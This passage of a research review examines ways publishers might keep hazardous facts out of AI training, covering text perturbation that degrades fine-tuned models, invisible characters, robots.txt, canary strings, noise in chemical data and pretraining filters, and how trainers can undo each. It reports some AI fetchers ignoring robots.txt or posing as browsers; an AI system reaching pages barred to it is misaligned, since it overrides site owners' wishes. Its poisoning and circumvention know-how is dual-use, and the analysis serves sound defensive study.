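| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 41.2 |
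| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 51.7 |

TextCloak lowered the average score across six datasets by 17.7 points. None of the older methods in the comparison lowered it by as much as 3, though the comparison did not include Disclaimer Injection. Most of the drop from TextCloak came from two of the datasets. On MATH, MMLU-Pro and RACE, the model still did better after training on protected questions than with no fine-tuning. On MATH, training on protected questions raised its score by 13.8 points, compared with 17.8 for clean ones.

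Zhao and colleagues call the damage to the surrogate the key signal in training the rewriter, and on ARC-Challenge it clearly was. In a separate test, removing that signal from the reward raised the ARC-Challenge score from 42.7% to 74.4%, but raised the MedQA score only from 41.2% to 47.0%. So a rewriter rewarded only for preserving meaning and sounding natural still did most of the harm on medical questions. This is odd, and it makes it harder to predict which texts TextCloak will protect.

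### Other models and wary trainers

Qwen3-8B, the model in the table, is also the surrogate, but a publisher's surrogate will rarely be the same model that is later trained on the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested eight other models, four on each dataset, though not the same four each time. The average drop over these 24 combinations was about 16 points, nearly as large as for Qwen3-8B, but it varied widely. On MMLU-Pro, the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 55.6% to 16.5%. On RACE, Mistral 7B fell only from 77.6% to 76.3%.

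Adding five random tokens to the end of each question sometimes lowered scores more than TextCloak did. It brought Qwen3-14B down to 12.3% on MMLU-Pro and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on ARC-Challenge by 23 points, compared with 14.5 for TextCloak. Some models seem to be easy to disrupt in fine-tuning, so not all of TextCloak's effect is due to its wording.

Diluting the protected text with clean data helped the trainer surprisingly little. When protected questions made up only a fifth of the training data (200 of 1,000) and the rest came from a similar clean dataset, the score fell from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA and from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge. Using clean copies from the same dataset for the other four fifths made little difference, leaving the MedQA score at 31.3%. An image classifier, by contrast, can still learn well when only a fifth of its data is clean.

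Trainers who suspected the text had been altered could also convert it to lower case, remove punctuation, paraphrase it, or use adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues report that the protection generally survived all of these. Adversarial training helped the trainer most and removing punctuation least. The protection was also weaker when the trainer adjusted all of the model's parameters instead of a small set. Doing so costs more, but any well-funded company could afford it. The team concedes that TextCloak isn't guaranteed to work against every adaptive trainer and should not replace access control for sensitive data.

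### An exam score and a melting point

Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% on MedQA before fine-tuning, and training on clean questions raised its score by only 3.7 points. Training on questions altered by TextCloak lowered it to 41.2%, a loss of about 22 points from abilities the model already had. The dilution results also suggest this kind of damage. On some datasets, then, TextCloak acts more like Nightshade, which damages models, than like a tool that only stops them from learning the publisher's data.

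Sabotage may suit a publisher who wants companies to stop taking exam questions. A company that tests its model will see the score drop, discard the questions and go back to the original model, having lost some computing time and gained nothing from the data. But a company that doesn't test may release a worse medical model to people who had no part in taking the questions. Zhao and colleagues warn that the technique could harm legitimate models if someone applied it to data that others are entitled to use.

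The laboratory needs to know whether the model learns the melting point, and an exam score doesn't measure that. A model could do terribly on the exam and still answer "41 °C" when asked for talvorine's melting point. Nobody asked the model for a fact that appeared only in the protected data.

There is good reason to think it would. Suppose the laboratory releases the question "At what temperature does talvorine melt?" with the answer "41 °C". TextCloak might change the question to "After checking the storage range, at what temperature does talvorine melt?", but it would leave the answer unchanged, and fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the answer. With multiple-choice questions, thousands of examples share a handful of possible answers, so a cue can help the model guess the right letter without learning any chemistry. To produce "41 °C", however, the model has to store that number,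 even if there is a cue. At best, the cue would lead the model to link the number to the phrase about the storage range instead of to talvorine, and anyone who used the phrase in a question might still get the number out.

The same problem would arise if the trainer used the text of the paper. TextCloak's instructions require the rewriter to preserve every fact, because pharmacists couldn't use the result otherwise. A model that learns to predict the words of the rewritten paper will therefore have to predict "41" too. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on questions and answers, so nobody knows how the rewriting would affect pretraining. A trainer could also skip the laboratory's questions and write new ones from the paper, as O'Neill and colleagues did with their invented facts.

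### When the trainer rewrites everything first

Many developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before they train on them. They want cleaner text, or more of it, and are usually not thinking of protected documents. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) was an early example, and found that adding question-and-answer versions improved small models on specialised and general tests. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common instructions, one asking for clear prose in the style of Wikipedia and the other for a question-and-answer conversation.

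By 2026, developers routinely used language models to rewrite web text for training. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German language model for phones, calls the practice standard. The model's developers used Qwen3-8B to rewrite each web document as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, which reduced the text from 84 billion tokens to 73 billion. They think the missing tokens were mostly repetition, chatty phrases and other material with no educational value. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared rewriting instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens.

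Such rewriting can remove a protection that lies in the wording. A rewriter that turns the talvorine paper into a textbook passage is likely to drop a stray phrase about the storage range or a legal warning but keep the melting point, because textbooks include facts of that kind. A trainer may therefore strip out the protection without knowing it was there. *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose method supplied training data for a commercial model, found that the benefits of rewriting were similar across different families of rewriting models, so a publisher can't count on trainers choosing one that leaves the protection intact.

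Rewriting also weakens the natural protection that rare facts have in pretraining, because a trainer can turn one document into many versions. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B continued its pretraining on a small collection of texts. Repeating the originals improved its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on its own rewordings of them improved it by 16.6%. A much weaker model with 1 billion parameters did not produce useful rewordings, so better models help the trainer here too.

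There are two reasons not to dismiss the protections entirely. First, TextCloak and Disclaimer Injection both survived paraphrasing in their developers' tests, though turning a question into a textbook passage changes far more than a paraphrase does. Second, model developers don't rewrite all their training data. The German project rewrote documents that a filter had rated as educationally poor, and a scientific paper might score well enough to be used unchanged, but the model would then train on a protected paper that still contains "41 °C".

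### Figures, hidden characters and scrambled fonts

Papers contain figures as well as text, and newer models can learn from both. If the talvorine paper includes a labelled melting curve, protecting the text alone leaves the number in the figure. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) add faint noise to a picture and a short trigger phrase to its accompanying text, designing the two together so that the model attends to them instead of to the content. They report that this lowered the performance of nine open models on six datasets. But like TextCloak, the method leaves the answers in the training data unchanged, so it has the same difficulty with a single stated fact.

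A publisher could also leave the visible text alone and change the file behind it. *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) inserts invisible characters. GPT-2 normally reads "language" as one token, but an invisible character in the middle breaks it into four. *ExpShield* can also add whole random words and hide them with a web page's style settings. It places these additions next to the words that are hardest for a model to predict, because a model memorises a text mainly by learning those words. In the talvorine paper, one such word would be "41".

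They aim to stop a model from reciting a text, and they test this by trying to tell from the model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, success fell from 0.95 to 0.55 in one test with GPT-2, and from 0.99 to 0.63 with Llama 2 7B, a larger model. This measure is closer to the laboratory's problem than an exam score is, because it concerns particular documents. But a model could learn that talvorine melts at 41 °C without memorising the sentence that says so.

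Hidden characters are also easy to remove. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could delete every known invisible character, or run text recognition on an image of the page, which picks up only what people can see. They designed ExpShield for trainers who don't try to get round it, and argue that both countermeasures would be expensive across billions of pages. That is a fair point about text recognition, but deleting characters takes only one pass through the text, which trainers already make when they split it into tokens. Neither method would be expensive for someone who only wants the talvorine paper.

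The laboratory could go further by scrambling the font. It could store "17 °C" in the file and supply a font that draws "1" as a 4 and "7" as a 1. Readers would see "41 °C", but a program that copied the stored characters would get 17. Text recognition defeats this too, because it reads the page as drawn. A pharmacist who copied the number into a spreadsheet would also get 17, as would a blind pharmacist whose software reads the file aloud. The trick would therefore mislead some of the paper's intended readers and stop only trainers who don't use text recognition.

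Liu and colleagues expect that a trainer who noticed hidden characters would find it simplest to discard the whole document, avoiding both the cleaning work and any legal trouble. If so, the characters would protect the document mainly by signaling that its publisher doesn't want it used for training, which the publisher could do more easily in other ways.

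## Requests to leave a document out: robots.txt and canary strings

Without changing a document's content, a publisher can ask trainers to leave it out of their training data. Website owners do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should skip. People who write tests for AI models use a canary string, a unique code that they put in a document so that trainers can find it and drop it. Neither method makes it harder for a pharmacist to read about talvorine, but both work only if trainers cooperate.

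### Instructions for crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages in bulk. A well-behaved one first requests the site's robots.txt file and looks for its own name. If the laboratory didn't want OpenAI to train on the talvorine paper, it could put two lines in the file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /papers/talvorine.pdf
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. The two lines apply only to GPTBot, and nothing on the server stops it from downloading the paper anyway.

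The laboratory has to name every crawler that matters, including CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. Common Crawl's public archive is the main source of web text for training AI models, so if the laboratory bars only GPTBot, companies can still get the paper from the archive. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) examined 582,281 robots.txt files from popular sites and found 5,880 cases in which the rules for CCBot conflicted with those for a model developer's own crawler. It also found that FineWeb, a widely used training dataset that relies on CCBot, includes text from sites that explicitly restrict AI training. The laboratory could bar all crawlers by using an asterisk in place of a name, but that would also bar search engines, and pharmacists would then have trouble finding the paper.

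Few site owners opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found opt-outs on 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones. These figures overstate how many owners chose to opt out, because web platforms' default settings produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Where owners had to switch the opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1% did. A journal that wanted to keep hazardous papers out of models would therefore do better to set the opt-out itself than to leave the choice to authors.

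### Who obeys

Whether a crawler follows robots.txt depends on what it is collecting pages for. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found that major AI crawlers generally followed robots.txt and that some apparent violations came from other programs using a false name.

Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question have a worse record. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two websites they ran, and logged every request (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher or xAI's. xAI's also identified itself as an ordinary web browser, so a site owner couldn't have barred it by name. Both sites allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher broke a rule, but a fetcher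 that never reads robots.txt can't reliably follow it.

OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a person has asked for the page. When Cui and colleagues did their study, the company's documentation said that the fetcher that handles these requests would obey robots.txt, but the researchers found it opening barred pages on their own server.

TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday gives the company's fourth-quarter figure as 30%. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports that roughly 15% of page-fetching agents in Europe reached barred pages. The lower 2026 figure doesn't show that compliance improved, because it counts agents rather than requests. TollBit also gains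 customers if the problem looks large, and none of its figures separates training crawlers from other bots.

A robots.txt file would stop a chatbot from reading the paper while it answers a question, which perturbations can't do, but only if the file were in place before the paper went online and every fetcher obeyed it. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites that showed each visiting program different details, such as a different home town for the same person. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and traced the details in the answers to the programs that had collected them. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had seen. Once a search engine had indexed the content, adding a robots.txt file or even taking the site offline made little difference.

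Training is harder to check, because outsiders can't see what a company does with a page after downloading it. Cui and colleagues instead tested whether models had memorised restricted web content. Of the 2,622 sentences in their test, closed models had memorised 382 and open ones 93. They count such cases as violations, but a developer may have collected a page before its owner barred the crawler, or found the sentence on another site that quoted it. The first explanation is quite likely for older pages. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in some training collections. The explanation hardly matters to the laboratory, since the model has the sentence either way.

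### Standards and legal force

In the European Union, a request to be left out can be legally binding. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has reserved that use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify these reservations and comply with them. Much remains unsettled, according to Lawenda. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, and courts disagree on whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive's text and data mining exception applies to training a language model at all.

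The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common format for such requests. In the draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, August 2026), a publisher would write "train-ai=n" to refuse training. The working group had aimed to finish by that month, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, but the draft carries a warning that it doesn't reflect consensus. An earlier attempt to reach final agreement failed, and according to a summary on the group's site, the chairs cut contentious terms to get a minimal version done.

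The minimal version has only two categories, training and search, and search doesn't include generating summaries. The laboratory could therefore refuse training but would have no standard way to tell a chatbot not to read the paper and answer from it. Keller and Thomson write that "Preferences are not a security mechanism," and they let whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

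Copyright is poorly suited to this purpose anyway. It protects the wording of the talvorine paper but not the fact that talvorine melts at 41 °C, which anyone may restate. The journal, rather than the laboratory, may also hold the right to refuse. A copyright claim is unlikely to deter a trainer who wants the melting point in order to spoil medicine.

### A code that should never turn up

Canary strings come from *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. A model that has trained on the questions may simply remember the answers. BIG-bench, a large collection of such tests from 2022, therefore included a long random code in its files so that developers could filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a blog post, explains that discussions of the benchmark were also meant to carry the code. Many later benchmarks included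 it in their own canaries, so that a filter for the original code would catch them too.

Suppose the laboratory prints a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits on every page of the talvorine paper. A cooperative trainer can find the code with a text search, without a filter that classifies documents by content, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built. The code also stays with the file when someone uploads a copy elsewhere, whereas robots.txt covers only the laboratory's own site.

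Anyone can then ask a model for the code. There are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, codes of this length, so a model that produces the right one without searching the web hasn't guessed it.

The BIG-bench canary has a poor record by this test. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chatbot training, could both reproduce it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports the same of Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

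These cases prove that the developers trained on at least one document containing the code, but not that they trained on the benchmark itself. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the canary that Google likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but the model could have learned the code from blog posts about benchmarks. To show that the questions leaked, a tester has to get the model to reproduce them. In one such test, GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of 4 of the 19 tasks tested.

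Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary. Instead it removes text that contains benchmark questions, whether or not the canary is present. This would explain how Gemini could know the canary without having seen the questions. Google's approach also catches copies of a document that lack the canary, which a canary filter misses. Retyping the melting point or rewriting the paper would usually produce such a copy. But to use this approach, the laboratory would have to tell every developer exactly which fact to look for.

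A model's failure to produce the code proves very little, because models often fail to learn rare facts. A code that appears only in the talvorine paper might leave no visible trace even if the trainer ignored the request and used the paper. A code shared by thousands of papers would be much easier to detect, but it couldn't show which of them the model had trained on. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could do better by comparing the probability of the real code with those of 999 random ones. If the model had never trained on the real code, that code would have only a one in a thousand chance of ranking first.

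The design of the code also matters. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same 28-character code in its public files and its unpublished questions. If a model produces the code even though its developers never had access to the public files, the maintainers will conclude that the unpublished questions leaked. This lack of access is hard to establish, because any crawler can collect the public files. Using a different code for the unpublished questions would have avoided the problem. The maintainers also accept near matches, in case a model reproduces the code with errors. But 22 of the 28 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed those 22 and got the rest wrong would still match 79% of the code, so the threshold has to be higher than that.

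### Marking hazardous papers

Extending canary strings to hazardous research would take little new technology. People already put the BIG-bench string in blog posts about testing AI, and a journal could add a shared string to any paper its editors considered dangerous. Developers who agreed to the scheme would leave those papers out of pretraining.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary doesn't work if the developer wants the marked data. A developer who trains on marked benchmarks inflates the model's score. Marking hazardous papers could be worse than leaving them unmarked, because a developer can use the same text search that removes them from one training set to collect them for another.

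How much this helps a hostile trainer depends on the paper. If the subject is obviously dangerous, the trainer can use a language model to find the paper by topic, and the code only saves some computing. But the talvorine paper looks like dull storage advice, and a saboteur who would have skipped it learns from the code that an expert thought it could do harm. A topic filter would probably miss this paper too, so the code reveals the most in the same cases where cooperative trainers need it most.

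A two-line robots.txt rule that names a single paper also reveals the paper's address, since anyone can read the file. A rule that covers the whole site avoids this problem. Readers can infer almost nothing about a site's contents from such a rule, because so many opt-outs come from the default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies.

A journal could similarly hide its dangerous papers by marking many harmless ones too. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 papers are hazardous. If it marks only those, every marked paper is worth a saboteur's attention. If it marks all 100,000, only one in a thousand marked papers is hazardous, but models lose 99,900 harmless papers, and doctors who rely on chatbots get worse answers. If it marks the 10,000 papers in the most sensitive fields, and these include all the hazardous ones, one in a hundred marked papers is hazardous.

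The journal could also send developers a private list of papers to leave out. Saboteurs could not use the list to find hazardous papers unless someone stole it, but only developers the journal trusts would receive it. A private list is probably better than a public code if there are few hazardous papers and a handful of companies train the models most people use.

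## Chemical data with noise added before release

Leaving a whole paper out of training also removes its harmless parts. Chemists often have a large dataset in which only some entries are dangerous, and would like to share the rest. In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (2023), Campbell, Herington and White proposed releasing the whole dataset after adding random errors to the dangerous entries.

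Such a dataset pairs molecules with a measured property, such as toxicity. A model trained on the pairs can predict the property for molecules that nobody has tested. Drug developers use these predictions to avoid toxic molecules, but an attacker could use them to find toxic ones. In 2022, drug researchers had their own model search for toxic molecules as an experiment. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody tested the new ones, for safety reasons.

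One person with a home computer can train a capable chemistry model, and safeguards in chatbots don't help against someone who builds their own model. Campbell and colleagues therefore wanted to change the data itself. They hoped to stop lay people and small groups, such as the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but did not expect to stop states, which can produce their own data.

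### Changing the values or the molecules

The publisher first chooses a threshold. If toxicity is the worry, every molecule with a measured toxicity above the threshold counts as sensitive. The publisher then releases

$$\big(x_i+\delta x(y_i),\ \ y_i+\delta y(y_i)\big)$$

where x_i describes a molecule and y_i is its measured value, or label. The errors δx and δy are random numbers centred on zero for sensitive entries, and exactly zero for all others. The aim is a model f̂ that makes much larger errors on sensitive molecules (s = 1) than on the rest (s = 0):

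$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2 \mid s=1\big]\ \gg\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2 \mid s=0\big]$$

The model should stay accurate on ordinary molecules because their entries are still correct.

*Label noise* (δy) changes the measured values, and *feature noise* (δx) changes the descriptions of the molecules. Random numbers can't be added directly to a molecule, so Campbell and colleagues replaced each sensitive molecule with a related one and kept the original's measured value. To add more noise, they chose a less similar replacement.

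The two kinds of noise affect a model differently. Errors in the labels are as often too high as too low, so a curve fitted to many points still runs through the middle of them, though less steadily. Errors in the features spread the points sideways, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For a straight line, Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives the factor by which the slope shrinks:

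$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2}$$

Here σ_x is the typical size of the errors and σ_range is the natural spread of the feature. If the two are equal, the slope halves, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't restore it.

### Ten invented compounds

Suppose the laboratory has measured ten relatives of talvorine that differ only in the length of a side chain. Talvorine's side chain has length 9. The laboratory worries about compounds that would spoil in a hot truck, so it treats melting points of 50 °C or lower as sensitive.

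| Chain length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True melting point (°C) | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 41 | 40 |
| Released with label noise | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 62 | 32 | 46 |

If the laboratory omits the last three compounds, the other seven lie on a line that falls 5 °C with each step. Anyone can extend the line and predict 50, 45 and 40 °C for the missing ones. The prediction for talvorine is 4 °C too high, but a saboteur could still use these figures to choose which medicines to leave in the sun.

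Label noise does hardly any better. A straight line fitted to all ten released values predicts 51, 46 and 41 °C for the last three. For talvorine, the line is closer to the true value than the released 32 °C is, so a pharmacist who looks it up in the table gets a less accurate value than a saboteur who trains a model on the table.

Feature noise would leave the values 50, 41 and 40 in the table but attach them to the wrong compounds. In a larger table with many compounds of lengths 8, 9 and 10, a model could be flexible enough to fit this range separately. If the errors in length were as large as the natural spread in length, the model's slope over that range would halve, and it would predict about 46, 44 and 41 °C. The saboteur would find it harder to tell which compound melts first, but would still know that all three melt easily.

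### Noise compared with omission

Campbell and colleagues tested the method on a simple curve, on artificial data with 50 features, and on real measurements of lipophilicity, which is how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. They used lipophilicity as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Their model for the real data was a graph network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds.

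In 2023, Campbell, Herington and White found that omitting sensitive data "does well in general", that label noise alone was insufficient, and that feature noise worked about as well as omission but was adjustable. In 2026 they published a much larger study under the same title and reached a different conclusion about omission. When 10% or 50% of the lipophilicity data was counted as sensitive, leaving it out did not make the model less accurate on sensitive molecules.

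The two studies measured accuracy differently, which probably explains part of this reversal. The 2023 study used squared error, which is large when predictions are far from the true values. The 2026 study used rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the molecules in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. A model trained without any high values may predict them all too low and still rank the molecules correctly. Rank correlation is the better measure for someone looking for the most extreme molecule, because that search depends on the order.

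The table shows how much rank correlation fell under strong feature noise.

| Share counted as sensitive | Artificial data, sensitive | Artificial data, other | Lipophilicity, sensitive | Lipophilicity, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | almost none | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 37% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 113% | 60% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the correlation dropped slightly below zero.)

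In the top row, on the lipophilicity data, the model could no longer rank the sensitive molecules at all but predicted the others almost as well as before, which is what a publisher would hope for. The method works much less well when half the data is sensitive, because one network learns from all the entries and the errors spread to its other predictions.

Rank correlation within the sensitive group also doesn't show whether the model can still tell sensitive molecules from ordinary ones, which matters because an attacker might be content with any sensitive molecule. The team's analysis of the trade-off supports omission more than their conclusion does. Among the settings that kept both security and usefulness reasonably high, some of the best used omission and others used feature noise, though the effects of omission were harder to predict.

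The biggest problem is that a trainer may be able to recognise the altered entries and delete them. This leaves the same file as omitting those entries before release, and on the lipophilicity data omission protected nothing unless nearly all the data was sensitive. In the talvorine example the altered entries would be easy to spot, because feature noise leaves the melting points correct and the altered entries are those at 50 °C or below. Campbell and colleagues list noise detection among the things that still need testing.

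### Hiding information and destroying it

Perturbations to images and text hide information that remains in the file, so a later method may recover it. An altered photograph of a cat still shows the ears, for example, and a question rewritten by TextCloak still comes with its answer. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to graphs, including a standard collection of small molecules. Its program changes the listed types of a limited number of atoms so that models learn a shortcut, but it leaves the bonds and labels unchanged. The bonds limit what each altered atom could have been, so a later program might well repair some of the changes.

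Label noise can destroy information. Suppose a trainer knows that the laboratory's errors have a standard deviation of 10 °C, and sees talvorine's melting point listed as 32 °C. That entry is only about one and a half times as likely if the true value is 41 °C as if it is 45 °C. A model built in 2040 would get the same ratio from the entry, because the ratio depends only on the listed value and the noise. The noise has raised the Bayes error, the lowest error that any method could achieve, for pharmacists as well as for future models.

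Adding noise removes each molecule's exact value, but the trend across many molecules survives. Kolmar and Grulke (2021), of the US Environmental Protection Agency, showed this in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*. They were studying whether a model can be more accurate than its training data, not testing noise as a protection. They added label noise to eight chemical datasets, trained four kinds of model on each, and compared the predictions with both the noisy and the original values.

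In the same lipophilicity collection that Campbell and colleagues used, each extra unit of noise raised the error by about 0.4 units when measured against noisy values, but by only 0.02 to 0.06 when measured against the original values, so the noisy values made the models look much worse than they were. *Benchmarking Active Learning Protocols for Ligand-Binding Affinity Prediction* reports a similar pattern in data on how strongly molecules bind to proteins, where label noise obscured the fine detail but kept the large-scale structure.

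Kolmar and Grulke added fairly mild noise, with a standard deviation of at most 14% of the range of values. Campbell and colleagues added noise of up to 5 units to values on a scale from −1.5 to 4.5, but label noise still had little effect on the graph network when 10% of the data was sensitive.

So label noise would suit the talvorine laboratory, which wants to protect one number, better than the chemists for whom Campbell and colleagues designed it. Those chemists need to hide the trend, because an attacker needs it to search for new molecules. The laboratory could hide talvorine's melting point of 41 °C by adding enough noise to the printed figure, but its paper would then lack a usable melting point.

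Feature noise distorts the trend more, but some of the distortion can be reversed. Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to correct a straight-line fit for errors in its inputs if they know how large the errors are. Ting extended the correction to neural networks in December 2025 by treating the true inputs as unknowns and estimating them together with the model. When the errors were as large as the natural spread of a single feature, an ordinary network learned half the true slope, while the corrected one recovered nearly all of it.

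Ting tested this on artificial data and simulated starlight, where the errors are small random numbers of known size. Swapping one molecule for another creates messier errors, so the correction may not work on them. Still, a publisher who relied on flattening to protect numerical data in 2023 would have been relying on an effect that researchers learned to correct in neural networks less than three years later.

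### What the trainer can add to the file

Even if noise destroys a value in one file, a trainer may be able to recover it using other files. If the laboratory adds fresh noise each time it updates its table, a trainer can average the versions. The error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of versions, so 25 releases with a typical error of 10 °C give talvorine's melting point to within about 2 °C. The laboratory can prevent this by drawing the noise once and reusing it, but another laboratory could still publish the same measurement with different noise, or with none.

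The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* explains that a data holder cannot know what other information an adversary has, so a safe release may later become unsafe. In its example, researchers identified people in an anonymous set of film ratings by comparing it with a few ratings posted publicly. The lipophilicity data has the same weakness because it came from ChEMBL, a public database where anyone can look up the clean values.

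Campbell and colleagues tested the case of a trainer who has some clean data. They took models trained on protected datasets and fine-tuned them on growing shares of the original sensitive entries. When half the data was sensitive, feature noise kept accuracy down considerably better than omission or label noise, as long as the trainer had no more than half of the clean entries. When 90% was sensitive, about a tenth of the clean entries was enough to restore accuracy under every method. Training then took an average of 259 passes through the data after feature noise, compared with 160 after omission, but the extra passes matter little for a model that trains on a home computer.

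A trainer can also take new measurements. For talvorine, this requires a sample and a thermometer. Measuring toxicity is slower and more dangerous, so noise in toxicity data should delay an attacker longer. But noise can also reveal which compounds to measure. In the table of ten compounds, the first seven released values lie on a perfect line and the last three do not, and anyone who wonders why will measure those three first.

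The noise may do the most harm to people with the best reasons to want the data. A toxicologist who screens new medicines needs a model that is accurate about the most toxic molecules, but the publisher has added noise to the data on those molecules. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that accurate toxicity predictions help prevent accidental harm, and they present their method as a first step. They have not yet tested it on data about dangerous chemicals, very little of which is public. They also have not tested it on models that sort molecules into classes such as toxic and non-toxic, although many of the relevant datasets use such classes.

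A more recent project on chemical misuse, *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), restricts access to its data instead of adding noise to it. Its team left the most sensitive material out of the archive and reviews each researcher's request for the rest, aiming to answer within 30 working days.

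## Models trained without the dangerous data

If the laboratory could protect the talvorine paper perfectly, a model trained on the protected version would know no more about talvorine than one trained without the paper. Researchers can already produce the same ignorance by filtering training data, and several teams have tested how long it lasts. Their results show the most a publisher could gain by keeping a model from learning something.

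The laboratory controls only its own paper, while a model developer with a good filter can also leave out the reviews, product sheets and forum posts that repeat the melting point. So if people can still get a filtered model to supply the missing information, they could do the same with a model trained on protected papers.

### Filtering half a trillion tokens

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of the WMDP questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had a language model list terms typical of 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. The search took little compute, and more than 90% of the documents passed it.

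A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then check the flagged documents so that the harmless ones were kept. The strictest filter dropped everything the search had flagged, without using the classifier. A milder filter used the classifier in the last stage of training, where it kept nearly half of the flagged documents. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The text search would probably miss the talvorine paper unless the journal had marked it.

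The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, but that score is hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The team therefore built harder tests. The filtered models did no better than chance on one that required the model to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

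Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic language, and some of their models became easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to produce toxic language, whereas it can learn a scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it. If they are right, a melting point is a good candidate for filtering.

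### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and train it further, and its developer can't recall it after release. To imitate a hostile trainer, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the documents about dual-use biology for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose knowledge the team had tried to suppress after training. The suppression also wore off when the team fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

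In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." This claim is too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs cost about $50. They treat that as roughly the price of undoing the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that point. The difference matters little in practice because, as O'Brien's team concede, a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

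*SHRED* found that the WMDP documents lack the answers to many of the questions. Some of the resistance may therefore be due only to gaps in the fine-tuning text, and a trainer with better documents might have restored more.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting good documents would be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they think that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is plausible for a whole field of knowledge, where someone has to find thousands of relevant papers and judge which ones matter. It doesn't help the talvorine laboratory, because a trainer who wants the contents of one published paper needs only that paper.

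### Supplying the missing page

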